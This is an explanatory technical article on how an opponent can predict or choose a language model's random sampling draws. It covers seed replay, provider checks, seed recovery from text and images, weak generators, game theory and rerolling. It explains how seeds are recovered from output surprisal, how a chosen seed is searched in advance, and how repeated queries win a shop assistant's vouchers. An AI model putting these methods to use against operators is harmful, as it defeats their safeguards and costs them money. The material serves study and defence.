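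Replaying a model also requires knowing the generator's position in its random stream, because the seed alone isn't enough once the generator has moved past the start. The position can be hard to track. For example, llama.cpp doesn't draw a random number when one token passes the top-p threshold alone, so the hundredth token of an answer may use the ninetieth number. When the serving program is open source and the seed is known, anyone can generate the same numbers again without a record of the original computation. This is an exception to Beckers's 2025 argument that modelling a real sampler exactly would require intricate details of its generator and seeding, and that this wasn't possible in practice because a model keeps no record of its computation.

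Finally, the replay has to run on similar enough hardware and software, since rounding differences can change a close choice.

### Checking a provider with Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues have the best measurements of how well a replay works. Their method, Token-DiFR, checks whether a provider runs a model as advertised. A provider might, for example, compress the weights to save money or have a bug in its sampler. The provider and the checker use the same seed, and the checker recomputes every draw with a trusted copy of the model.

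As before, $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ its Gumbel noise and $T$ the temperature. The checker finds the token $\hat t$ that should have won and compares it with the token $t^*$ that the provider returned:

$$\delta = (z_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

If the tokens are the same, $\delta$ is zero. In the earlier example, "left" totaled 0.507 after the noise and "right" totaled 1.500. A provider that returned "right" would score 0, and one that returned "left" would score 0.993. Rounding often explains a tiny gap but rarely a large one. The checker caps extreme gaps, including those for tokens that the cut-offs should have removed, and averages the scores over many tokens.

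The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each model answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer, about a million tokens per configuration. Sampling used a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 50. The reference setup was vLLM on one NVIDIA H200 processor. Karvonen and colleagues compared it with honest variations, such as an older A100 processor or different serving software, and with deliberate faults. The table shows how often the provider's token matched the checker's.

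| Provider's setup | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the checker's | 99% | 99% | 100% (rounded) |
| A100 processor | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hugging Face software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temperature of 1.1 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Karvonen and colleagues put agreement under a shared seed at over 98%, although the mixture-of-experts model fell below that on different hardware or software. For that model, 100 tokens were enough to distinguish a wrong seed from rounding differences in an honest run almost every time, and 300 were enough to detect 4-bit weights. When the honest setups included different processors, the average score did not reliably reveal a wrong temperature, even with 10,000 tokens.

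The results from the faulty setups also suggest that an opponent with the right seed but a heavily compressed copy of the model would still predict more than 90% of tokens correctly, and that getting the temperature slightly wrong would make little difference.

Even the wrong seed gives the right token about four times in five (bottom row), so a 98% match is less impressive than it sounds. Most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain, and any seed would produce them. The correct seed improves accuracy on the tokens that were in doubt. For Llama, it cuts the mismatches from 24% to about 1%.

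Liu and Han replayed texts from two small models and separately tested the tokens that had not been the model's first choice. They recovered at least 97% of these tokens with the right seed and 4% with another seed.

### Forecasting is harder than checking

The checker has the provider's text, so it only has to recompute each token from the provider's preceding tokens. A mismatch at token 20 therefore doesn't affect token 21. The checker can also process the whole text at once, typically at three to five times as many tokens per second as generating it.

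A forecaster has to generate the text. The checker's match rate applies only until the first mistake, because after that the forecaster is continuing a different text. If each token matches with probability $m$ and mismatches are independent, the chance of getting all $n$ tokens right is $m^n$.

| Match rate per token | 10 tokens all correct | 100 tokens all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
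| 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 92% | 43% | 0.02% |

Mismatches are unlikely to be fully independent, because they happen where two tokens are nearly tied, and some texts have many more such places than others. If half of all texts matched at 99.5% per token and the other half at 96.5%, the average would still be 98%. But the chance of forecasting 100 tokens correctly would rise from 13% to 32%, almost entirely because of the easier texts.

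### Why a short decision can still be predictable

If a model answers "left" or "right" immediately, the forecaster has to predict only one token. That token is harder to predict than average, because its probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. But with the same random numbers, a rounding change like the one that raised the driver's chance of continuing from 0.667 to 0.736 would alter the answer in only 7% of cases, so the forecast would be right 93% of the time. Someone who always guessed "left" would be right 67% of the time.

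A forecaster can also tell which predictions rounding is unlikely to change. In the example above, "right" scores 0.993 higher than "left" after the noise is added, so rounding would have to change the gap by that much to reverse the result. If the totals had been 1.50 and 1.49, the forecaster would know not to rely on the prediction.

When the model reasons first, the forecaster may still predict its decision despite getting much of the wording wrong, if the reasoning leads towards one conclusion. Similarly, server load in the tests described earlier often changed the wording of an answer but rarely the result.

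For a deliberately random choice, however, the last draw matters. In vLLM, the random numbers for a request with its own seed depend on the position in the answer. Swapping a word in the forecast for another with the same number of tokens keeps the decision at the same position, so it uses the same random numbers, but making the forecast one token longer changes them.

Suppose the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning and then chooses "left" two times in three, and that any mistake in replaying the reasoning makes the predicted choice unrelated to the real one. If each token matches 98% of the time, the forecast would be right only 61% of the time, while always guessing "left" would be right 67% of the time. The forecaster should trust the replay only when no other token came close to being picked at any of the 100 steps.

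### What different opponents can compute

The table compares four opponents who are trying to predict the immediate choice between "left" and "right".

| What the opponent has | What they can compute | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| The weights and the seed | The choice, except when rounding changes it | Usually above 90% |
| Access to the same service, where they can set the seed | The choice, if they know the seed of the request they want to predict | Similar, if the service repeats seeded answers reliably |
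| The weights and some earlier text, but not the seed, which is short | The odds at first, and the choice once they have found the seed | 67%, then usually above 90% |
| Repeated queries without the seed | Only the odds | 67% |

An opponent who can set the seed can send the same input with the same seed and read the answer, without having the weights or knowing anything about the sampler. If rounding makes the answers vary, they can send the request several times and take the most common answer. They still need the full input, and setting the seed doesn't help if the application they are trying to predict uses a fresh seed they can't see.

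A commenter in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* called OpenAI's seed setting "quite pointless" because the model's scores change from run to run. The complaint is reasonable for a developer who wants a long answer repeated word for word. But this variation gives an operator little protection against prediction, because small changes in the scores rarely alter a one-word decision.

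An opponent can estimate the odds more precisely by repeatedly querying the model without a seed. A hundred answers would normally give the probability of "left" to within about 9 percentage points, and 10,000 would give it to within 1. But if every call gets its own draw, the opponent's chance of guessing correctly is at most two in three, even with perfect knowledge of the odds.

People who check providers without a shared seed face the same limit. Karvonen and colleagues describe a test that compares a provider's answer with about 100 reference answers to the same prompt. It can show that the answers fit the model's odds, but not which answer the provider should have drawn. They also found that a provider using a compressed model could pass a simpler test, based on how probable its tokens were on average, by adjusting the model's temperature.

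### How to find a seed from text

An opponent who knows the model and the prompt can search for the seed in two stages. The first stage, which takes the most computation, is to run the model once over the observed text to get the probability of each token. The opponent then generates the random numbers for every possible seed and checks, without running the model again, whether they would have produced the observed tokens.

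Suppose the first word was "right", which requires a random number of at least 0.667 under inverse transform sampling. About two-thirds of the wrong seeds give a smaller number, so the opponent can discard them. In general, after a token with probability $p$, a fraction $p$ of the wrong seeds remain possible. The same is true of Gumbel-max, because a wrong seed selects that token with probability $p$.

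With a seed of $b$ bits, there are $2^b$ candidates. After $n$ tokens, the expected number of wrong seeds that remain is about

$$2^b \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i = 2^{\,b-S}, \qquad S = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_i.$$

The quantity $S$ is the text's total surprisal in bits. "Left" contributes 0.58 bits and "right" 1.58. A token with probability 1 contributes nothing, because every seed would have produced it.

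Identifying a 32-bit seed therefore takes roughly 32 bits of surprisal. At half a bit per token, that is 64 tokens, after which one wrong seed remains on average. Another 20 tokens would reduce that average to about 0.001. In Karvonen and colleagues' reference setups, average surprisal ranged from 0.39 to 0.74 bits per token, so 32 bits would take between 43 and 82 tokens, or a short paragraph.

A single one-word decision reveals far too little to identify the seed, but an observer can combine a series of decisions if a private server uses one generator for all of them. Choices between "left" and "right" at these odds average 0.92 bits each, so 35 in a row provide 32 bits, and about 46 would leave little doubt about the seed. The observer could then compute the 47th choice before the model made it.

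Finding a seed is useful to an opponent only if the seed affects choices the model hasn't made yet. If every request gets an independent seed, the opponent learns only how the model made a past choice. The opponent may be able to predict later choices if the operator reuses a seed or the generator continues from one request to the next. A long answer that the opponent reads as it arrives is also a risk, because the opening paragraphs might reveal the seed that determines the ending.

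### Seed recovery from language models

Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Steganography Without Modification*, recovered seeds from text in this way. They wanted to show that a sender could hide a 32-bit message in the seed, but an opponent could use the same method. They ran six open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters in llama.cpp, which uses inverse transform sampling. Each model wrote 125 texts of up to 500 tokens, each with its own random 32-bit seed.

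When they knew the prompt, they found the exact seed for 84.5% of the 750 texts. Successful searches took an average of 34 seconds on one H200 processor. The success rate was 97% for English news stories but only 57% for computer code, where brackets, keywords and indentation are often nearly certain and so have low surprisal.

Some searches failed because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. "Hello" might be one token or "Hell" followed by "o", and the second version uses two random numbers instead of one. The program had to follow each possible division until no seeds matched it, and 44 texts exceeded the 100-second time limit.

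The method also worked without the prompt, though it needed more text. Mächtle and colleagues ran the model with an empty prompt, which gave only approximate probabilities, and counted how many of the text's tokens each seed would have matched. The right seed no longer matched every token, but it matched far more than the others. At a temperature of 1.1, seed recovery was almost perfect with 600 to 800 tokens, except for code. Testing all 4.3 billion seeds took about 12 seconds, plus the time to run the model over the text.

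A secret prompt therefore doesn't keep the seed secret, but it can make the next choice harder to predict, because the opponent needs the model's odds as well as the random numbers. Recovering the seed without the prompt also required a top-p of 1. With a lower value, llama.cpp skips some random numbers, and an opponent who doesn't know the prompt can't tell which ones.

Higher temperatures made seeds much easier to recover. In a separate test with texts of up to 1,000 tokens and no prompt, the researchers recovered no seeds at a temperature of 0.1, just under half at 0.7, and between 66% and 74% at 1.1. More random text has more surprisal, so it reveals more about the seed. Lowering the temperature would hide the seed better, but it would also make the model's choices easier to guess without the seed.

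Most of the experiments used llama.cpp, but Mächtle and colleagues report that the approach also worked on the kind of sampler vLLM uses. All the experiments used open models that the researchers ran themselves. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case of anyone recovering a seed from a commercial text service.

Such an attack would face more obstacles. The opponent would need the weights, or an interface that returned the probabilities, and would also need to know which generator the provider used. On a busy server, other people's requests might use numbers from the same stream. If the service hid the model's reasoning, the opponent wouldn't know how many random numbers the model had used before the visible text began. But an operator who runs an open model with default settings removes several of these practical difficulties.

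### Seed recovery from image models

The evidence from real users' output is stronger for images. Most image models start from a grid of random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. Traces of the starting noise remain in the result, so even without the prompt, an opponent can generate the noise for each possible seed and see which is closest to the finished image.

Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, built SeedSnitch, a tool that identifies the seed used to generate an image. The reference program for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a popular image model, chose its seeds from only 100,000 values. SeedSnitch found the right seed for all 1,000 test images, in 85 seconds on average.

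They then studied images shared on the website CivitAI and found they could recover about 95% of the seeds, in 140 minutes each. Several popular image programs generated their starting noise with PyTorch on the computer's main processor, where PyTorch keeps only the last 32 bits of a seed. Even a 64-bit seed therefore gave one of only 4.3 billion possible starting grids.

The researchers wanted the seeds to help them steal prompts, not to predict future images. Seeds are also easier to recover from images than from one-word decisions, because a single picture contains traces of thousands of random numbers. But the 32-bit limit comes from the generator, so it would also apply to a text sampler that used it.

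### How long a seed has to be

Each extra bit doubles the number of seeds to test, but a program may choose its seed from far fewer values than the format allows. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) describes a program that took its seed from the server's clock, measured in microseconds. An observer who could narrow the starting time to a 10-second window had only 10 million seeds to try. The paper also reports that one version of Keras, a machine-learning library, chose its default seed from 1 billion possible values.

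The table applies the speed of the text search above, 4.3 billion seeds in 12 seconds on one processor.

| Seed | Possible values | Equivalent bits | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known default, such as vLLM's 0 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Microsecond clock, 10-second window | 10 million | 23 | 0.03 seconds |
| Number from 1 to 1 billion | 1 billion | 30 | 3 seconds |
| Random 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | 32 | 12 seconds |
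| Random 64-bit number | 18 billion billion | 64 | 1,600 years |
| Random 128-bit number | 3 × 10³⁸ | 128 | 3 × 10²² years |

Most opponents could not find a 64-bit seed by trying every value, but one with 10,000 processors could try them all in about two months. No foreseeable amount of hardware could try every 128-bit seed.

### Ordinary and cryptographic generators

A long seed prevents this kind of search, but an opponent may not need to search if the generator is weak. Ordinary generators are fast and their output looks random in statistical tests, but they aren't designed to resist someone who studies their output to predict what comes next.

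PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister to generate random numbers on a computer's main processor. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (2026) points out that anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs from this generator can reconstruct its internal state. They can then compute every later number without learning the seed.

The same paper lists vLLM among the programs that use the Mersenne Twister by default. That is probably wrong for most deployments, because vLLM normally runs on graphics processors, where PyTorch uses Philox instead. Philox isn't secure either. Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2025), in *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI*, found practical attacks that need few resources on both Philox and Threefry, another generator common in AI software.

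These weaknesses don't automatically let an outsider predict text. The Mersenne Twister attack needs the generator's complete outputs, which malicious code on the server might be able to read. Someone who sees only the text learns a range for each number. If the word is "left", for example, they know only that the number was below 0.667. A short seed is therefore the more immediate weakness against an outsider.

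No feasible computation can distinguish the output of a cryptographic generator from true randomness, so seeing any number of past outputs doesn't help anyone predict the next one. This holds only if the seed is secret and hard to guess. A 32-bit seed allows only 4.3 billion possible streams, and an opponent can test them all.

Common software often gets only one of the two parts right. Prabhu and colleagues found that PyTorch and NumPy normally take their default seeds from the operating system's secure source of randomness, but then pass them to ordinary generators. That is enough for shuffling training data, because nobody is trying to guess the order, but it offers less assurance when an opponent would gain from predicting a model's next choice.

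## What an opponent gains by predicting or choosing the draw

An opponent who can predict a model's next random choice may win every time, gain nothing, or end up worse off, depending on the game. In some games the model's owner also gains from being predictable. An opponent who can choose the draw, for example by asking again until the answer suits them, doesn't need to predict it.

### Matching pennies

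Suppose an opponent and a model play matching pennies, in which both players choose heads or tails at the same time. The opponent wins $1 from the model if the choices match and pays the model $1 if they differ.

If the model chooses heads half the time, an opponent who can't predict the draw breaks even on average, even if they know the model's probabilities. An opponent who knows the draw wins $1 every round. One who predicts it correctly with probability $a$ wins $2a - 1$ dollars a round on average, so an opponent using a replay that is right 93% of the time, like the one in the last section, would win 86 cents a round.

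When the odds are uneven, the opponent also gains from knowing the probabilities. If the model chooses heads two-thirds of the time, the opponent can always choose heads and win an average of 33 cents a round. Knowing the draw then adds only another 67 cents a round.

When language models choose on their own, their odds are often very uneven. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested them on a version of the game with unequal prizes. For example, the matcher might win $4 for matching on heads and $1 for matching on tails, while the other player wins $1 for any mismatch and nobody loses anything. If the matcher chose heads more often to pursue the larger prize, the other player could win more than half the time by always choosing tails. In equilibrium, the matcher chooses heads half the time and the other player chooses heads one time in five.

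Without a tool for randomising, the models in the study chose nearly the same action every time and responded to their own prize, as people had done in earlier experiments. Some models that had the tool stopped using it when their prize rose. An opponent needed relatively few observations to earn more than the equilibrium payoff, and experience with one agent could help against others running the same model. Keeping the draw secret does little to protect a model this predictable. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that the wording of the game also mattered. When the prompt insisted on one final strategy, models were much less likely to consider the game-theoretic solution and tried to out-think the opponent instead.

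### Learning the probabilities or the action

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes mixed-strategy simulation of an AI agent, which reveals the probability of each action it might take, from pure-strategy simulation, which reveals the action it will take.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the difference between learning a robot's probabilities and learning its action. Suppose Bob sends a robot that plays each action a third of the time. If Alice learns only its probabilities, she is no better off, but if she learns its action, she wins every game. Bob could instead choose at random between three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Alice would then win every game just by learning the probabilities of the robot he sent, because that robot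 has only one possible action.

An operator does something similar by making the draw outside the model and writing the result, such as "play rock", into the model's prompt. Anyone who can read the prompt and run the model then knows the action without needing the seed.

### When a predictable robot is easier to trust

Players who could both gain by cooperating may want to be predictable. In Kovařík and colleagues' main example, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. The table shows what Alice and Bob gain, in thousands of dollars, with Alice's gain first.

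| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't predict the robot, Bob will send one that steals the money. She expects this and walks out, so both of them miss a profit of $20,000.

Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to learn the robot's action before she decides. If she always paid, Bob would send an honest robot, and she would be tempted to save the fee. If she never paid, he would be tempted to send a thief. So in the new equilibrium, they both randomise.

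Let $d$ be the probability that Bob sends a thief. In thousands of dollars, trusting blindly earns Alice $20(1-d) - 100d$ on average. Paying for the prediction earns her $20(1-d) - 2$, because she walks out if she finds a thief. Her two options earn the same when $d$ is 2%. An honest robot always earns Bob 20, and a thief earns him 100 only if Alice trusts it blindly, so his two options earn the same on average if she trusts blindly 20% of the time. At these probabilities, Alice gains $17,600 on average and Bob gains $20,000.

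If the price of a prediction fell to $500, Alice would still pay for it 80% of the time, but Bob would send a thief only 0.5% of the time. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, proved the general result that as the price varies between certain thresholds, the predictor's strategy stays the same and only the other player's changes.

Prediction makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Alice is convinced Bob will send a thief, she will still walk out without paying. Cooperation also requires that Alice meet the same robot she tested, and that the robot be unable to tell a test from the real loan. With a language model, the real run must use the same draw as the test. If the server makes a new draw, the test gives Alice only one sample of what the robot might do.

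### Why the probabilities may not be enough

Suppose Alice can learn only the robot's probabilities. Bob can now send a robot that cooperates with probability $x$, and trusting it earns her

$$20x - 100(1 - x) = 120x - 100$$

on average. This is positive as long as $x$ is above 100/120, or 83.3%. Bob therefore has no reason to send a robot that cooperates more often than that. (Kovařík and colleagues assume that Alice trusts the robot when she is exactly indifferent. Otherwise Bob would have to make it cooperate very slightly more often.) At 83.3%, Bob earns $33,333 on average when she trusts it, compared with $20,000 for complete honesty.

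A cooperation rate of 85% would leave Alice enough to cover her $2,000 fee. But she pays the fee before she learns the rate, so Bob doesn't need to take the fee into account. Alice foresees that the prediction will never pay for itself and doesn't buy it. Without the prediction, the game is the same as before, and she walks out.

Bob therefore loses the deal because his draw is secret, even though Alice can learn everything else about his robot. Kovařík and colleagues proved a similar result for every game in which the robot sees Alice's move before making its own and never passes up an option that would be better for both players. In these games, letting Alice learn the robot's probabilities cannot create an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the old ones.

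The outcome changes if Alice can trust the robot partially, for example by using a safer bank in a country with higher taxes. Partial trust earns each of them 10 if the robot cooperates, but if it defects she loses only 25 and Bob gains 25. Her average gain from partial trust is $35x - 25$. Full trust is better for her only if

$$120x - 100 \ge 35x - 25,$$

so $x$ has to be at least 75/85, or 88.2%. Bob wants full trust, so he has to make the robot at least that honest. Alice then gains $5,882 on average from trusting it, which is more than the fee.

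In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a thief otherwise. Alice pays for the prediction 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without checking. The table compares average gains when the fee is $2,000.

| What Alice can learn | Her options | Alice's gain | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full trust or none | $0 | $0 |
| The robot's action | Full trust or none | $17,600 | $20,000 |
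| Only its probabilities | Full trust or none | $0 | $0 |
| Only its probabilities | Full, partial or no trust | $3,400 | $17,200 |

### When prediction does harm

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, being predictable never helps. Kovařík and colleagues' 2023 paper gives the example of a number-guessing game in which the guesser wins 1 from the other player for a right guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. With numbers from 1 to 100, a guesser who can't predict the choice loses 0.98 a round on average, while one who can predict it wins 1 every round if nothing is deducted for predicting.

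Prediction can also prevent a partnership. In another of their examples, Alice invites Bob to start a business that will earn each of them 100. Bob protects the profits with a random four-letter password. Alice could try to guess it and steal the money, but a wrong guess would send her to jail, and with 456,976 possible passwords she won't try. If she could predict Bob's choice, she would steal the money, so Bob would refuse the partnership. Both would therefore prefer that Alice be unable to predict the password.

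Learning only the probabilities does no harm here, because Alice learns only that every password is equally likely. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) combined the password game with the partial-trust game to construct a case where learning the probabilities can help both players but learning the action can't. The robot's owner would want its honesty to be predictable and its password to be secret. If both come from one stream of random numbers, revealing the seed to prove the robot's honesty also reveals the password.

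Even the predictor can lose. Suppose Alice chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right, with these payoffs (Alice's first).

| | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Bob does better with left whatever Alice does, so she predicts left, chooses down and gets 2. If Bob knows that she will predict his action and respond to it, he can choose right. Her best response is then up, which raises his payoff from 1 to 2 and cuts hers from 2 to 1.

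A predictor can also penalise the act of randomising. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to a wide audience in 1969, a person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one holding $1,000. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the person to take that box alone. Nozick stipulated that the being also leaves the closed box empty if it predicts a randomised choice, so a person who decides by tossing a fair coin would get $500 on average.

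The stipulation suits a predictor who can foresee that someone will toss a coin but not how it will land. A predictor who knew a language model's seed could also predict the result of the model's random draw, and so could treat the choice like any other.

### How many random bits a long game needs

A model that plays 1,000 rounds of matching pennies from one 32-bit seed can look perfectly balanced and still lose almost every round. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) calculated how much such a player can lose to an opponent who knows its program but not its seed. They first assumed an opponent with unlimited computing power.

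The opponent lists every possible seed and chooses the move that most of them would produce. After each round, they cross off the seeds that the model's move rules out, as in the seed search in the last section.

If the remaining seeds are evenly divided, the opponent has only an even chance of winning the round but will be able to cross off half the list. If the seeds all agree, the opponent crosses off none but is certain to win. Either way they make progress. Budinich and Fortnow measure it with a single number, the opponent's winnings so far minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of seeds left. If a fraction $p$ of the seeds predict the more common move, this number rises on average by

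$$2p - 1 - p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The first part, $2p - 1$, is the expected winnings, and the rest is the expected number of bits learned about the seed. The sum is 1 when $p$ is 1/2 or 1, and larger in between. At $p = 2/3$, it is 0.33 + 0.92 = 1.25.

With a $b$-bit seed, the number starts at $-b$, so after $n$ rounds it is at least $n - b$ on average. At least one seed is always left, so the logarithm can't be negative, and the opponent's total winnings are also at least $n - b$ on average. In Budinich and Fortnow's terms, an opponent can win at least $g$ a round on average from a player who has fewer than $n(1-g)$ random bits.

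For a 32-bit seed and 1,000 rounds, the opponent's guaranteed average gain is $1 - 32/1000 = 0.968$ a round, or $968 in total. Over 100 rounds, the average is 0.68. With a 128-bit seed, the opponent would still gain 0.872 a round over 1,000 rounds, but only by listing more seeds than any computer could ever test.

A player with too few random bits can do no better than use them up and then become predictable. With 900 bits for 1,000 rounds, for example, a player could toss a fair coin for the first 900 rounds and follow a fixed pattern for the last 100. An opponent who knew the plan would break even in the first 900 rounds and win the other 100, for an average of 0.1 a round. No strategy with 900 bits can guarantee a smaller loss.

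### Short seeds against opponents with limited computing power

Real opponents can't list every seed if the seed is long enough. Budinich and Fortnow therefore also considered players whose computing time is limited to some fixed power of the number of rounds. A short seed can then be enough, but only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers rely on several likely candidates, but nobody has proved that any of them is one-way.

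If one-way functions do exist, both players can use a number of random bits equal to any small power of the number of rounds $n$, such as its square root (1,000 bits for a million rounds), and neither can gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies. The theorem holds only for sufficiently long games, and Budinich and Fortnow don't work out how long, so an operator can't use it to check whether a particular seed is long enough.

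The proof uses the opponent as a test of randomness. One-way functions make it possible to build cryptographic generators, whose output no efficient test can tell from true randomness. If an efficient opponent could reliably beat such a generator at matching pennies, anyone could test a sequence by letting the opponent play against it and checking whether the opponent wins too often. So no efficient opponent can beat the generator by more than a tiny amount. If one-way functions don't exist, every efficient generator with a short seed is partly predictable from its past output, so an opponent can make a profit.

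*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extended these results to other games. In any repeated two-player zero-sum game, players with unlimited computing power need as much randomness in every round as they would to play the game once. Rock-paper-scissors takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits a round, so 1,000 rounds take about 1,585 bits. The paper measures randomness by entropy instead of counting coin tosses, so the result also covers players whose random source is biased.

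They also showed that an efficient opponent can gain an advantage if one-way functions don't exist. In a zero-sum game where no action is always at least as good as the others, the opponent can play safely while learning the other player's seed from that player's moves, then exploit that knowledge. The proof guarantees a gain in only one round, and how much more an efficient opponent could win was still an open question.

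Players who can reward and punish each other may need very little randomness. Hubáček and colleagues describe a game in which both players get 3 a round if they cooperate, and either can get 6 by betraying the other. The victim can then punish the traitor, who gets at most −3 in each remaining round. Both players therefore cooperate until the last round, when no punishment can follow, and only then play matching pennies. Each player needs one random bit, however long the game is.

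### Opponents who see each result

An opponent who can't predict any draw may still benefit from seeing the results. Computer scientists have studied this with online algorithms, which handle requests one at a time without knowing what comes next.

The standard example is paging. Suppose a computer's fast memory holds 100 pages of data. When a program requests a page that isn't there (a miss), the computer fetches it from slower storage and removes another page to make room. The competitive ratio is the worst-case ratio of the computer's misses to the fewest possible if all the requests were known in advance.

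If the computer follows a fixed rule, an adversary needs only 101 pages to make every request a miss, by always requesting the one page that is missing from the fast memory. Someone who knew the sequence in advance would remove the page whose next request was furthest away, and would miss at most about once every 100 requests. No fixed rule can therefore achieve a ratio of misses below 100.

Random removal can reduce the ratio to the harmonic number $H_{100} = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/100$, which is about 5.2. *Competitive Paging Algorithms* proves that no randomised method can do better, and *On-Line Paging against Adversarially Biased Random Inputs* lists two methods that achieve it. But this ratio applies to an adversary who must fix all the requests before the computer makes any random choices.

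*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) compared three kinds of adversary. The table applies the paper's results to 100 pages. A method called RANDOM always removes a page chosen at random.

| Adversary | How the adversary works | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Fixes all the requests in advance | 100 for the best fixed rule, 5.2 for the best random method |
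| Adaptive online | Sees each result before the next request, but has to manage their own memory as they go | 100 for RANDOM |
| Adaptive offline | Sees each result, and can manage their own memory with hindsight | 100 for the best fixed rule, about 519 for RANDOM |

Randomising does not help against an adaptive offline adversary. Ben-David and colleagues proved this by treating the requests and answers as a two-player game. A winning strategy for the adversary would beat every fixed rule, and would therefore beat any random mixture of fixed rules on average. So if some randomised method guarantees a given ratio, the adversary has no winning strategy against that ratio, and the computer always has at least one safe answer. A fixed rule that always picks a safe answer guarantees the same ratio.

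This adversary never sees a random number before the computer uses it. An adversary who knew all the random bits in advance would be stronger still, and would in effect be facing a fixed rule. Boyar, Ellen and Larsen (2020) explain in *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries* that researchers have therefore tended not to study randomised methods against such an adversary. They found that the result doesn't always hold in distributed systems.

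In matching pennies, seeing the last draw doesn't help an opponent, because each round starts afresh. Seeing past draws does help in paging, because they determine which pages are in memory now. An opponent can likewise gain from seeing a model's past draws if they have lasting effects, even if each draw is independent and secret until it is made.

Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, point out that an adversary who sees which items enter a random sample can make sure it contains only the smallest ones. Suppose a model checks each of a supplier's invoices with a 10% probability and announces each decision immediately. After each decision, the supplier makes all later invoices larger than that one if it was checked and smaller if it wasn't. Every checked invoice will then be smaller than every unchecked one, even though the supplier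 never predicted any of the draws. The operator could prevent this by announcing the decisions only after all the invoices have arrived.

Woodruff and Zhou call an adversary who sees only the results "black-box" and one who also sees the program's internal state and randomness "white-box". A white-box adversary is especially dangerous if a program reuses its random choices. For example, an internet provider might estimate how concentrated its traffic is by giving each address a random plus or minus sign, adding up the signed traffic and squaring the total. On average, this gives the sum of the squares of each address's traffic. But someone who knew the signs could send equal amounts from a plus address and a minus address, which would cancel and keep the estimate at zero however much they sent.

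New random draws help a program even if the adversary sees them all afterwards. *Improved Algorithms for White-Box Adversarial Streams* (2023) uses a version of the white-box model in which the adversary knows every past random number but chooses each input before the program draws new ones. *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues, 2022) showed that cryptographic methods can also reduce the memory a program needs against an adversary with limited computing power, even though the program has no secret key.

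### Asking again until the answer is right

A requester who can keep asking can get an unlikely result without knowing anything about the draw. Suppose an online shop's assistant gives each customer a 1% chance of a half-price voucher. On a $200 order the voucher is worth $100, so the shop expects the offer to cost $1 per customer. But if a customer can try again by starting a new conversation, the chance of getting at least one voucher in $k$ tries is $1 - 0.99^k$.

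| Tries | Chance of a voucher | Average cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $1 |
| 10 | 10% | $10 |
| 69 | 50% | $50 |
| 100 | 63% | $63 |
| 300 | 95% | $95 |

Each new try is worth $1 to the customer (1% of $100), so it makes sense to continue as long as the customer values the time and trouble of a try at less than $1. A program that sends the requests automatically would cost far less than that per try.

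If the prizes vary gradually, a few tries are enough to get close to the best one. Suppose the assistant picks a discount uniformly at random between 0% and 50%. A single draw averages 25%, but the best of four averages 40% and the best of nine averages 45%.

Redrawing is just as effective in matching pennies. If the opponent can reject the model's choice once and make it choose again, a fair model matches the opponent's choice three times in four. The opponent wins an average of 50 cents a round without predicting anything.

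The shop needs one draw per customer, however often that customer asks, unlike the absent-minded driver, who needed a separate draw for every call. A response cache provides this only until the stored answer expires. If that takes five minutes, a customer can make 300 tries in 25 hours. A seed computed from the prompt doesn't work either, because the customer can get a new draw by changing the wording. The shop would have to make the draw once, record it under the customer's account and reuse it. Customers could then get another draw only by opening another account.

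### Choosing the seed in advance

If the shop's application lets customers set the seed, a customer with a copy of the model and the full prompt can search for a winning seed before contacting the shop, which takes about 100 tries on average. The customer then sends a single request with that seed. The shop's records show only that request and its lucky answer, instead of the hundreds of requests left by someone who redraws.

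Rounding differences might change the result on the shop's server. To reduce that risk, the customer can keep searching for a seed that makes the voucher win by a wide margin.

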